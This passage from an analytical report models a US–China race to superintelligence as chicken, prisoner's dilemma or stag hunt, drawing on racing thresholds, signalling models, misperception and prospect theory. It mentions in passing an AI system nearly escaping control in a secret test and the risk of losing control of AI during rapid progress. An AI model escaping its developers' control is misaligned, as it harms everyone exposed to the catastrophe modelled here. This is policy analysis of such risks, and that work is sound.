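A state that races alone wins a prize worth 10. A state that joins a race turns a certain loss into an even chance of winning, which is worth only 5 if losing is harmless. The second racer adds almost as much danger as the first, so a state may accept the danger of racing alone but refuse to join a race, which makes the game chicken. Joining is worth more when losing is harmful. If the harm is 10, joining is worth 10, the same as racing alone. Chicken is ruled out by the point where the harm reaches about 8.3, because the second racer adds slightly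 less danger than the first.

A larger prize can make the game chicken again. If winning is worth 20 and losing is still worth −10, the game is chicken when p is between 14.3 and 16.7 per cent. So even if two governments put the same odds on catastrophe, one that is ambitious but could live with second place is more likely to be in a game of chicken, while one that sees second place as subjugation is more likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma.

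### Four thresholds and four worlds

In a May 2026 preprint, Roussel and colleagues put the values of winning and losing into a more general model with four main variables. In the model, two states choose once between racing and pausing.

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard in computing power, research and economic size.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so a W of 1 leaves the loser with nothing.
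- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, falls on both states. A catastrophe is worth −C to each, and C can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes a given lead count for less.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. But one of the two states always wins in their formula, so σ works more like luck.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the winner's AI is safe if the winner paused but carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it raced. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes, and on an older survey in which the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. The surveys had no separate questions about racing and pausing, so the 15 per cent figure is a modelling choice.

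Each state has two thresholds for C, which makes four in all. Above its cooperation threshold, a state pauses if its rival pauses. Above its unilateral break threshold, it pauses even if its rival races. Greed is zero at the cooperation threshold and fear is zero at the break threshold. If q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and B is 0.15 ÷ σ, the thresholds are:

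cooperation = (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

break = (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

For two equally capable states, q is one half. The formulas then give these values for the three settings that Roussel and colleagues illustrate:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Cooperation threshold | Break threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

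If C is below the cooperation threshold, equally capable states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Preemption". If C is between the cooperation and break thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt ("Trust"), where mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. If C is above the break threshold, both pause ("Safe Harmony"). The fourth world, "Subversion", occurs only when one state is well ahead.

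These thresholds are fairly low. In the first row, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it. Lowering the risk from 15 to 5 per cent raises the cooperation threshold to 2.9 but lowers the break threshold to 5.2, because in this model a racer that gives up less safety also gains less speed.

Yet *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers by the Chair Ethics and AI group at KU Leuven, concedes that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. In the model, states can think this without believing a catastrophe is unlikely or mild. In the first row, two states that each expect the other to race will both race unless a catastrophe is almost nine times as bad as a safe win is good.

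Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks later that year, and several governments have since set up AI safety institutes. But a government can set up a safety institute and still want to win the race. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers to winning it.

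### Why the model never produces chicken

In chicken, a state races if its rival pauses and pauses if its rival races. In this model, that would require C to be below the state's cooperation threshold and above its break threshold. The following check uses the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, who do not discuss chicken.

The break threshold is lower than the cooperation threshold only if 0.85 × e^B is less than 1, which requires σ to be above about 0.92. In that case, 1 − e^(−B) is less than 0.15, so the cooperation threshold is below W × q − 1. Neither W nor q can exceed 1, so the cooperation threshold is negative, and the game can be chicken only if C is negative. That would make a catastrophe better than a safe loss with W at 1. The same argument holds for any level of risk and whichever state is ahead.

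The reason is that a second racer adds little danger. In the first row of the table, racing raises a state's chance of winning by 32 percentage points whatever its rival does, but the first racer adds about 12 points to the risk of catastrophe and the second adds only about 3. A state that would accept the larger increase in risk for that improvement in its chances therefore has no reason to refuse the smaller one.

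In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state can do better by pausing than by racing against a racing rival if C is high enough. An equally capable state that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins, nobody suffers a catastrophe. When C is very high, that chance is worth more than the extra speed. Pausing against a racing rival is never the better choice in Tan's model, where the follower is in as much danger as the leader.

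### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

In Subversion, the leader is far enough ahead that it can pause and still probably win. The laggard has little chance unless it cuts corners. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, C is 2 and the capability gap is 0.2. The leader then has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and a 62 per cent chance if only the laggard races. The formulas give these payoffs:

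| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| T, races alone | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| R, both pause | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| P, both race | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| S, pauses alone | 0.51 | −0.26 |
| Game | Harmony | Prisoner's dilemma |

The leader pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. Neither state has chicken preferences, even though the result looks like an equilibrium of chicken, with one state racing and the other holding back. The laggard does not need to frighten the leader into pausing, and the leader cannot persuade the laggard to stop by pausing first.

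With these numbers, Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. If C is lower, the leader races too, because it would pause with the laggard but not alone. If C is higher, the laggard pauses too.

A lead can also have the opposite effect. In the example at the start of this section, where losing costs 10, suppose that the leader wins a mutual race 80 per cent of the time. When p is 6 per cent, the leader is in a prisoner's dilemma and so races. The laggard is in chicken and gives way, because joining the race would add almost six percentage points to the risk of doom for only a one-in-five chance of winning.

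A leader that stops keeps a 62 per cent chance of winning in the first example but is certain to lose in the second. A state with a large lead might be in the first position, but it is closer to the second if its rival could catch up during the pause.

### Whether the first superintelligence would be decisive

The value of winning depends on how much power superintelligence would give the first state to build it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects several claims, including Aschenbrenner's, that superintelligence would provide such an advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

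Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question this in *Against racing to AGI*. They distinguish being first from having a large lead. If AI capability were divided into numbered levels, a state at level 30 might easily dominate a rival at level 15 but have no such power over one at level 29. A state that won the race by a few months might therefore gain very little lasting advantage.

They also think a large lead would be hard to build and keep. If extra computing power and data bring ever smaller improvements, catching up is easier than improving on the best model. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, or steal the leader's model. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would reliably stop a well-resourced state that made theft a top priority. If theft failed,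 the follower could sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

Even a large lead in software might take time to become military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that this is unlikely to happen quickly. On this view, an army needs large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics could delay their manufacture.

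Aschenbrenner argues, however, that a small lead might quickly become enormous if AI systems took over AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. They consider none of these points conclusive.

They present their argument in a series of payoff tables, intended only as rough rankings. The first table represents the case for racing, with T at 4, R at 3, P at 2 and S at 0. They lower P to 1 because a mutual race is more dangerous than advocates of racing assume, then lower T to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Greed is now 0 and fear is 1, so the game is on the boundary between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Racing is still never worse than holding back, but it is no better if the rival holds back.

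Lowering T alone seems incomplete. If the winner cannot dominate the loser, losing is less terrible, so S should rise when T falls. If S rose to 1.5, fear would be −0.5 and a state would do better to give way to a racing rival. With T at 3.5 instead of 3, that game would be chicken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also say in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would lower P further. They take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain its rival will, so they leave open whether fear is positive or negative.

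For the United States and China, the stakes of the race depend heavily on whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser. Contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree about how a race would affect stability. One of them, the political scientist James Fearon, argues that even a very capable AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never rehearse such an operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. In his view, even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead would still not dare to invade.

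If Fearon is right, both winning and losing matter less. In the opening example, suppose winning is worth 5 instead of 10 and losing is worth 0. The game is then chicken when p is between 2.4 and 4.8 per cent. Scepticism about dominance therefore weakens the case for a prisoner's dilemma, but it does not by itself make states eager to cooperate, because each would still like to race alone even though winning would be worth less.

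Rendall and colleagues are less confident about the limits of superintelligence. They suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that governments act on what they believe, so a leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has as much fear, in the game-theoretic sense, as one who is right.

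### When only the lead counts

A government might care less about how much power it has than about how much more it has than its rival. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, represent this with a rivalry coefficient, ψ:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

Catalini and colleagues call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. They assume that safety work slows the growth of capability, so a state that pauses to do more of it becomes less secure if its rival races on. Both states therefore cut safety to the minimum.

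The formula produces a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ, the rivalry coefficient, is greater than 1. Suppose a state has a capability of 5 if it holds back and 8 if it races. Racing always adds 3 to its security, so greed and fear are both 3 whatever ψ is. ψ only affects how mutual restraint compares with mutual racing.

| Rivalry coefficient (ψ) | R, both hold back | P, both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
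| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 | Deadlock |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Boundary between the two |
| 2 | −5 | −8 | Prisoner's dilemma |

When ψ is 1, the state values only its lead. Two equal powers get zero however capable they are, and they also get zero if a catastrophe leaves both without any AI under their control, so the state gives shared ruin no weight. When ψ is 2, it would prefer shared ruin, worth zero, to mutual restraint, worth −5. It is hard to believe that any government would keep this ranking if shared ruin meant extinction.

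Catalini and colleagues leave catastrophe out of the formula because they think strategic defeat is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. If catastrophe is included, and c1 and c2 are again the expected losses from it with one and two racers, greed becomes 3 − c1 and fear becomes 3 − (c2 − c1). All the games in the extended RAND model, including chicken, are then possible again.

*Economics for the Global Economic Order* (2023) warns more broadly against thinking in rankings. Only one country can be number one, so governments that think this way treat every gain for one side as a loss for the other and overlook agreements that would make both better off. A treaty that reduced the danger equally for two rivals would not change the lead, so a government that cared only about its lead would see no benefit in it.

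### The case that mutual racing beats mutual restraint

Like the RAND model, Roussel and colleagues' model cannot produce deadlock when a catastrophe does any harm, because the states lose nothing by waiting. Castro and AEI think a pause would delay valuable benefits, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that getting the benefits of well-aligned AI sooner would be better.

Suppose that in the opening example losing lowers a state's payoff by 10, and that waiting now lowers each state's payoff by 5 when both hold back. R falls from zero to −5, and the other payoffs stay the same.

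| p | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Deadlock |
| 2.5–10% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10–13.6% | Chicken |
| Above 13.6% | Harmony |

At low levels of risk, both states would now rather race than wait. The delay also creates a new range of risk levels at which the game is chicken. It makes mutual restraint less attractive, which raises greed (the incentive to race when the rival holds back), but it has no effect on a state whose rival is racing anyway. Someone who regrets every year without advanced AI might therefore want to race if the rival holds back, but give way at the same level of risk if the rival races.

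Another argument for deadlock is that slowing AI down also slows safety research. Researchers learn more about controlling powerful systems when they have powerful systems to study, and those systems could do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. If safety research could not progress without more capable AI, mutual restraint would mostly postpone the danger.

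Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a race leaves less time to learn from each system. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each system before a new one replaces it. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety. Tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use if pressure to keep up prevents the state that runs them from stopping when a system fails. And laws, treaties and defences against misuse take time to develop, however quickly AI improves. If this argument is right, a mutual race has a much higher risk of catastrophe than mutual restraint, and deadlock is plausible only to someone who thinks both risks are small.

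Sarah Kreps argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that faster development could make war less likely. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. Similar uncertainty contributed to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Faster development would shorten this period, leaving governments less time to misjudge each other. Once AGI existed, they could use it to predict how a rival might react to sanctions or a blockade, and so avoid some accidental escalation.

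Kreps's argument supports deadlock only under certain conditions. She assumes that governments can see roughly how capable each other's systems are, for example from published test results and computing power in use. She admits that a state that discloses this information may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not, and calls that problem a prisoner's dilemma. She also recommends moving "quickly but thoughtfully", whereas a state that races accepts less safety work to move faster.

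Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that developers under competitive pressure would be so careful. In the same collection, he notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if others do. By 2025, outside testers often had only days or weeks to examine a new model, though two years earlier companies had sometimes held one back for many months. More efficient testing may explain some of that change, but Brundage points out that companies were releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found, which is hard to explain by efficiency alone.

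## When neither state knows how dangerous the other thinks AI is

Most of the models so far assume that each government knows how its rival ranks the four outcomes. But that ranking depends on how likely the rival thinks a catastrophe is, and a government can only guess at this, because foreign leaders may fear AI more or less than they claim.

Suppose each state is privately either alarmed or unalarmed about an AI catastrophe. Game theorists call a private characteristic like this a player's type. An unalarmed state always races. An alarmed state's choice depends on r, the probability that its rival holds back. These are two invented sets of payoffs for an alarmed state:

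| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 50 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Chicken | 70 | 60 | 20 | 30 |

With the stag hunt payoffs, greed is −10 and fear is 10, so the state should hold back only if r is more than one half. With the chicken payoffs, greed is 10 and fear is −10, so the state should hold back only if r is less than one half.

Suppose an alarmed government puts r at 60 per cent, then lowers it to 40 per cent after learning that its rival has dismissed the officials in charge of AI safety. The government should change its mind in both games, but in opposite directions. The values below are expected payoffs.

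| | Value of holding back | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, r = 60% | 40 | 38 | Hold back |
| Stag hunt, r = 40% | 30 | 32 | Race |
| Chicken, r = 60% | 48 | 50 | Race |
| Chicken, r = 40% | 42 | 40 | Hold back |

To estimate r, a state starts from its prior belief, the probability it assigns, before either state acts, to its rival being alarmed. This is an upper limit on r because an unalarmed rival never holds back, and r is lower if alarmed states sometimes race too. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type of each state does as well as it can, given its prior belief and what the other state's types do.

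In the stag hunt, alarmed states can hold back in equilibrium only if the prior probability that each state is alarmed is at least one half. If it is 40 per cent, both states race, whether or not they are alarmed. There is then a 16 per cent chance that both are alarmed and race even though each prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. At higher priors, it is still an equilibrium for both states to race.

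In chicken, alarmed states always hold back if the prior probability that the rival is alarmed is below one half. Above that, they can't all do so, because each would think its rival likely to hold back and would race instead. If the two states behave alike, each alarmed state randomises so that r, the chance that its rival holds back, is one half. With a prior of 80 per cent, an alarmed state holds back 62.5 per cent of the time, and with a prior of 100 per cent, only half the time. Spreading alarm from half of governments to all of them therefore produces no extra restraint. In the stag hunt, it could raise the chance of mutual restraint from 25 to 100 per cent.

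These calculations treat the two states' levels of alarm as unrelated. The levels probably rise and fall together, since both governments read much of the same research and hear about the same accidents. An alarmed state should then think its rival is more likely than average to be alarmed. Suppose 40 per cent of states are alarmed, but an alarmed state faces an alarmed rival 70 per cent of the time. Alarmed states can now hold back in the stag hunt. In chicken, they can no longer all hold back, and if they behave alike, each races about 29 per cent of the time.

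### Incentives to misstate alarm

In both stag hunt and chicken, a state is better off if its rival holds back. A rival with stag hunt payoffs holds back if it expects restraint, so a state facing one wants to seem alarmed by AI, whereas a state facing a rival with chicken payoffs wants to seem unafraid, because that rival holds back if it expects a race. A government that doesn't know which payoffs its rival has doesn't know whether to pretend to be alarmed or unafraid.

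In a stag hunt, an unalarmed government that intends to race has reason to pretend it is worried about AI, because its rival could then hold back and leave it to race alone. Official warnings about AI are therefore weak evidence of restraint. Suppose a state starts with a 40 per cent probability that its rival is alarmed, and alarmed governments always issue warnings. If half of unalarmed governments also issue them, a warning raises that probability to about 57 per cent, enough for a stag hunter to hold back. If all of them do, the probability stays at 40 per cent.

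In chicken, a government has a strategic reason not to warn that AI is dangerous, so a warning is more believable and a confident dismissal of the danger is weak evidence. An outsider who doesn't know which game two governments are playing therefore can't tell which of their statements to discount.

Officials also have other audiences. A minister might exaggerate the danger to win support for regulation, or play it down to attract investment. But a statement's domestic effects can also make it more informative abroad. If public warnings lead to strict rules for a country's own AI companies, a government that secretly wants to race has a reason not to issue them. The formal model in *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) suggests that a state can sometimes credibly reassure a rival just by maintaining a cooperative public narrative, which earlier work had mostly dismissed as talk with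 no consequences for the speaker.

### Baliga and Sjöström's arms race

Real governments are not simply alarmed or unalarmed. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström allow for degrees in a model of two states deciding whether to build new weapons, which corresponds here to racing. In Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, each state has its own cost of racing, c, which the other cannot see. Mutual restraint is worth zero. A state gets µ − c if it races alone, −c if both race, and −d if only its rival races. So:

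greed = µ − c

fear = d − c

For AI, c could include the damage a government expects from rushing, so that a more alarmed government has a higher c. In the 2004 model, µ is small and d is larger than any possible c. Nearly every state then has stag hunt payoffs, but the few with c below µ always race.

These few states can be enough to make every state race. In an example calculated for this report, µ is 4, d is 100, and every cost between 0 and 80 is equally likely. The 5 per cent of states with costs below 4 always race. A state with a cost of 6 would hold back if it were sure its rival would too, but a one-in-twenty chance that its rival always races is enough to make it race. Once states like this race as well, the share racing is 11 per cent, and states with slightly higher costs start to race too. Repeating the argument raises the share to 18, 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 per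 cent. Both states race for certain, although 95 per cent of states like mutual restraint best.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race is certain whenever the "multiplier condition" holds. If F(c) is the share of states with a cost of c or less, the condition is that F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost. It fails when low costs are rare enough. Suppose 5 per cent of states had costs below 4 and the rest had costs above 50. Even a state with a cost of 50 would race only if it thought its rival at least 48 per cent likely to race, so the spiral would stop at 5 per cent. Mutual racing would still be an equilibrium, but no longer the only one. In an AI race, mildly worried governments can therefore matter more than the few that see no danger, because they race out of fear of those few and so give more worried governments a reason to race too.

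Talking first can help, even though nothing forces a state to tell the truth. Baliga and Sjöström let each state call itself a "dove" or a "hawk" before choosing whether to race. In their equilibrium, the states most reluctant to race call themselves doves. So do the states most eager to race, which hope to race while a reluctant rival holds back. States in between care most about matching their rival, so they call themselves hawks, because a state that does so can always tell from the rival's announcement what the rival will do. If both states say "hawk", both hold back. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both race. If both say "dove", the eager states race and the reluctant ones hold back.

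In one equilibrium of the example above, this cuts the chance that both states race from 100 to 32 per cent. There is a 44 per cent chance that neither races and a 24 per cent chance that only one does. In this equilibrium, about 64 per cent of states are sincere doves, 19 per cent are insincere doves and 17 per cent are hawks. If the states that always race are rare enough, the chance of a race is close to zero.

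Baliga and Sjöström find historical examples of all three kinds of talker. In 1912, Britain sincerely sought to avoid a race with Germany in Dreadnought battleships, but Germany took a hawkish stance. In 1935, Hitler signed a naval agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, but he did not intend to respect it. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. A government that warns about AI may likewise be a sincere or insincere dove, and one that talks tough about winning may still reach an agreement.

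### The same spiral in chicken

If µ is larger than d, the states in between have chicken payoffs instead. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) calls these states "opportunists" because each wants to do the opposite of its rival. The more reluctant opportunists give way because their rival might be a committed racer. The less reluctant ones expect this and become more willing to race, which makes still more of the others give way.

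A reputation for eagerness therefore has different effects in the two games. Suppose costs run from 0 to 120, with every cost equally likely. Let µ be 20 and d be 100 in the stag hunt, and the reverse in chicken. In both games, states with costs below 20 always race and those with costs above 100 never do. Now suppose everyone knows that one state's costs tend to be 10 lower than the other's. The model gives these chances of racing:

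| | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Each state, if their reputations are equal | 50% | 50% |
| The state known to be more eager | 65% | 65% |
| The other state | 60% | 40% |

In the stag hunt, a state known to be slightly less eager than its rival may race despite seeing a level of danger that would make the rival hold back, because the less eager state feels more threatened. In chicken, the rival takes the lead because the less eager state is known to be more cautious. Baliga and Sjöström also find that when the two states' views of the danger are closely related, chicken usually has several equilibria unless one state is known to be clearly more aggressive. Two governments alarmed for the same reasons may therefore have trouble working out which should give way.

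*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) describes a bargaining game in which aggression encourages aggression if the losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression encourages the rival to back down. Larger losses do not always make conflict less likely, because a state may be more willing to challenge a rival that it expects to concede.

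Other people can exploit these reactions. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist in one country who knows how its government feels and can only make public statements. In a stag hunt, only a hawkish extremist has any influence. A provocation makes each government expect aggression from the other, so both become more aggressive. In chicken, only a pacifist has any influence. A peace rally makes the foreign government bolder, which frightens the pacifist's own government into backing down. Their example is Bertrand Russell, whose Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament called for unilateral disarmament. On this reasoning, a large American protest against AI development might slow the American programme partly by making China more willing to race.

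Even with plenty of evidence, it is hard to tell which pattern a conflict follows. Baliga and Sjöström cite research by Jaeger and Paserman, which found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence either had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. The two sides of a conflict may therefore react as if they were in different games.

These models fit AI only loosely in one respect. They subtract the same private cost c from greed and fear, so a government's alarm reduces its incentive to race by the same amount whether or not its rival is racing. This assumes that a second racer adds as much danger as the first. If a government thought that one state racing alone was fairly safe but that both racing would be disastrous, the model would need two private costs for it, and its rival would have to guess both.

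### Kydd's account of costly reassurance

A government can support its words with actions that would be too damaging to take if the words were false. The political scientist Andrew Kydd develops this idea in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). His main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applies this result to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

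In Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), a benign state has stag hunt payoffs, with R at 2, T at 1, P at 0 and S at −1. A hostile state has T at 2 and R at 1, so it always gains by defecting in a single round. Trust is the probability that the other state is benign. A benign state cooperates in a single round only if trust is above one half, the same threshold as for the alarmed stag hunter above.

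The states in Kydd's model can do better because they play two rounds with different stakes. Suppose trust is only 20 per cent. With these payoffs, if the first round matters less than 40 per cent as much as the second, a hostile state will cooperate in the first round in order to exploit the other later. If the first round matters more than about 67 per cent as much, a benign state is afraid to cooperate in it. Between these limits, only benign states cooperate in the first round, so each state learns whether the other is benign or hostile. Two benign states can then cooperate safely in the second round.

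If trust is t (below one half), the first round's stakes must be between 2t and 2t ÷ (1 − 2t) times those of the second. At 10 per cent trust, they must be between 20 and 25 per cent of the second round's stakes. This range is narrow, but it never disappears. That is Kydd's answer to "offensive realists", who hold that states must assume the worst about each other because any signal will be either too dangerous for a benign state to send or safe enough for a hostile one to fake.

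When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, benign players identified each other best at intermediate stakes, as predicted. But they cooperated significantly less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust made cooperation harder, even though in theory the right stakes should have prevented this. Players remained quite uncertain about each other even after the most credible signals.

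An AI version of the first round might be a delay to one large training run. The delay would have to be long enough to deter a state that wanted to race, but short enough that a state wouldn't lose everything if its rival kept going. If a few months' lead is decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks it could be, even a modest delay might be too dangerous.

Kydd's method also depends on the rival wanting to match restraint. If a rival with chicken payoffs learned that a state was committed to holding back, it would race, and the state would lose the lead because of its signal. A state playing chicken gains more from an expensive commitment to race, such as building data centres that it would be very reluctant to leave idle. An observer might conclude that the state was not alarmed about AI, even though it was trying to avoid a mutual race that it feared.

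### Plous and the perceptual dilemma

Bayesian equilibrium models usually assume that states are uncertain about each other but share correct prior beliefs. Governments can also be confident and wrong. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1985) argued that this happened in the nuclear arms race. He surveyed the United States Senate and stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed both governments' public declarations. The answers suggested that each side liked mutual disarmament best but believed the other would rather be the only one armed.

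Plous called this a "perceptual dilemma". *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993) defines it by three conditions: each side prefers mutual arms reductions to every other outcome, wants above all to avoid disarming while the other arms, and believes the other most wants to arm alone. Each side therefore has the preferences of a stag hunt but thinks its rival has those of a prisoner's dilemma, so both arm. Plous also asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders wanted, and presented their answers as further support for this account.

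The evidence has weaknesses. The people standing in for Soviet leaders may not have shared their views, and senators had a reason to describe their own country as peaceful. Australian and Israeli legislators had less reason to flatter either superpower, but they were guessing at the superpowers' preferences. Plous also accepted in 1993 that Soviet and American preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, so the perceptual dilemma describes the later arms race better than it describes the whole period.

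The same mistake could happen with AI. Suppose the United States and China are both alarmed, but each is 90 per cent sure that the other is not. With the stag hunt payoffs from the start of this section, both race and get 20 each, when they could have had 60 each by holding back. Correcting the mistake would make restraint possible. With the chicken payoffs, each holds back because it expects the other to race, so by accident they both get 60. If they discovered the truth, each would be tempted to race, and they might end up with the outcome they like least.

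### Secret fears, secret progress and shared evidence

A state may not know how alarmed its rival is about AI, or it may not know how close the rival is to building powerful AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine the second kind of uncertainty in their race model. The difference affects whether negotiations can succeed. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) separates private information about preferences, such as how much a state minds the losses from fighting, from private information about military strength. If only preferences are private, a mediator can propose dividing the disputed resource in proportion to each side's strength, and both sides will prefer that to war. If strength is private, no method of bargaining can guarantee peace, because a strong state will demand more and a weak one has a reason to pretend to be strong.

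For AI, this suggests that states may find it harder to reach a settlement when they hide their progress than when they hide their fears. But the result about preferences assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over and that neither gains by striking first. A decisive lead in AI might be impossible to divide, and the first state to get one might have little reason to keep an earlier bargain.

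A government's alarm also differs from an ordinary preference because it may rest on evidence that its rival lacks. Suppose a state is alarmed because one of its systems nearly escaped control in a secret test. Sharing the evidence would show the rival that the state is alarmed, and could also raise the rival's own estimates of the risks when one state races alone and when both race. The rival might then no longer want to race alone. Reassurance about the state's intentions could not have had that effect.

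Other disagreements persist even when both governments have read the same research and seen the same test results. One may think misalignment is easier to fix than the other does. More disclosure would do little to resolve this, and even costly signals may not persuade those who most need persuading. *Price of Peace* (2020) describes two survey experiments with the American public on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to change their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals pushed opinions further apart. Governments have more information than the public, but they too may interpret a rival's signals according to what they already think of it.

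## How loss framing changes the ranking

The calculations so far assume that a government multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. People often choose differently, especially when they expect to lose something. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) gives a psychological account of how people choose between risky options. This matters in an AI race because a state that holds back against a racing rival expects to fall behind. Fear is positive, as in a prisoner's dilemma, if the state will risk a catastrophe to avoid that loss, and negative, as in chicken, if it won't.

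Prospect theory differs from the standard calculation in four ways.

- People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often their current position.
- A loss feels worse than an equal gain feels good (loss aversion).
- Each extra unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity), so losing 80 feels less than twice as bad as losing 40.
- People give small probabilities too much weight, and moderate and large ones too little (probability weighting).

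Because people judge outcomes against a reference point, a change of wording can change their choice. Levy's *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* gives the example of a medical treatment, which people judge differently when told that 90 per cent of patients survive than when told that 10 per cent die.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured these effects by asking 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median student found a 50 per cent chance of losing $200 as bad as a certain loss of $89, and so would have gambled to avoid a certain loss of $100. But the median student found a 1 per cent chance of losing $400 as bad as a certain loss of $14, although the average loss was $4. The median student would accept a 50 per cent chance of losing $100 only with an equal chance of winning at least $202.

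Their formulas for the value v of a gain or loss x are:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

The weight w that a person gives to a probability p is:

w(p) = p^g ÷ (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here g is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 50 per cent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 45 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance gets about 17 per cent.

### A certain loss or a gamble

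Suppose a state's rival is racing. If the state holds back, it will certainly fall behind, which is a loss of 40. If it races too, it will keep its position unless there is a catastrophe. Leave aside for now the danger that the rival could cause a catastrophe by itself. The average loss is 40 in each of these cases, but the formulas give different values:

certain loss of 40: −2.25 × 40^0.88 = −57.8

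50 per cent chance of losing 80: 0.454 × (−2.25 × 80^0.88) = 0.454 × (−106.4) = −48.3

10 per cent chance of losing 400: 0.1701 × (−2.25 × 400^0.88) = 0.1701 × (−438.5) = −74.6

The certain loss feels worse than the 50 per cent gamble but better than the 10 per cent gamble, so the state races in the first case and holds back in the second. If the state would also race against a restrained rival, the first case is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is chicken.

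Other gambles with the same average loss show where the preference changes.

| Chance of catastrophe | Size of the loss | Value of racing | Value of holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | −89.9 | −57.8 | Hold back |
| 10% | 400 | −74.6 | −57.8 | Hold back |
| 25% | 160 | −57.5 | −57.8 | Almost equal |
| 50% | 80 | −48.3 | −57.8 | Race |
| 80% | 50 | −47.1 | −57.8 | Race |

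With these parameters, a state facing losses will gamble only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 25 per cent. The median AI researcher's estimate is 10 per cent, and a state that shared it would be cautious.

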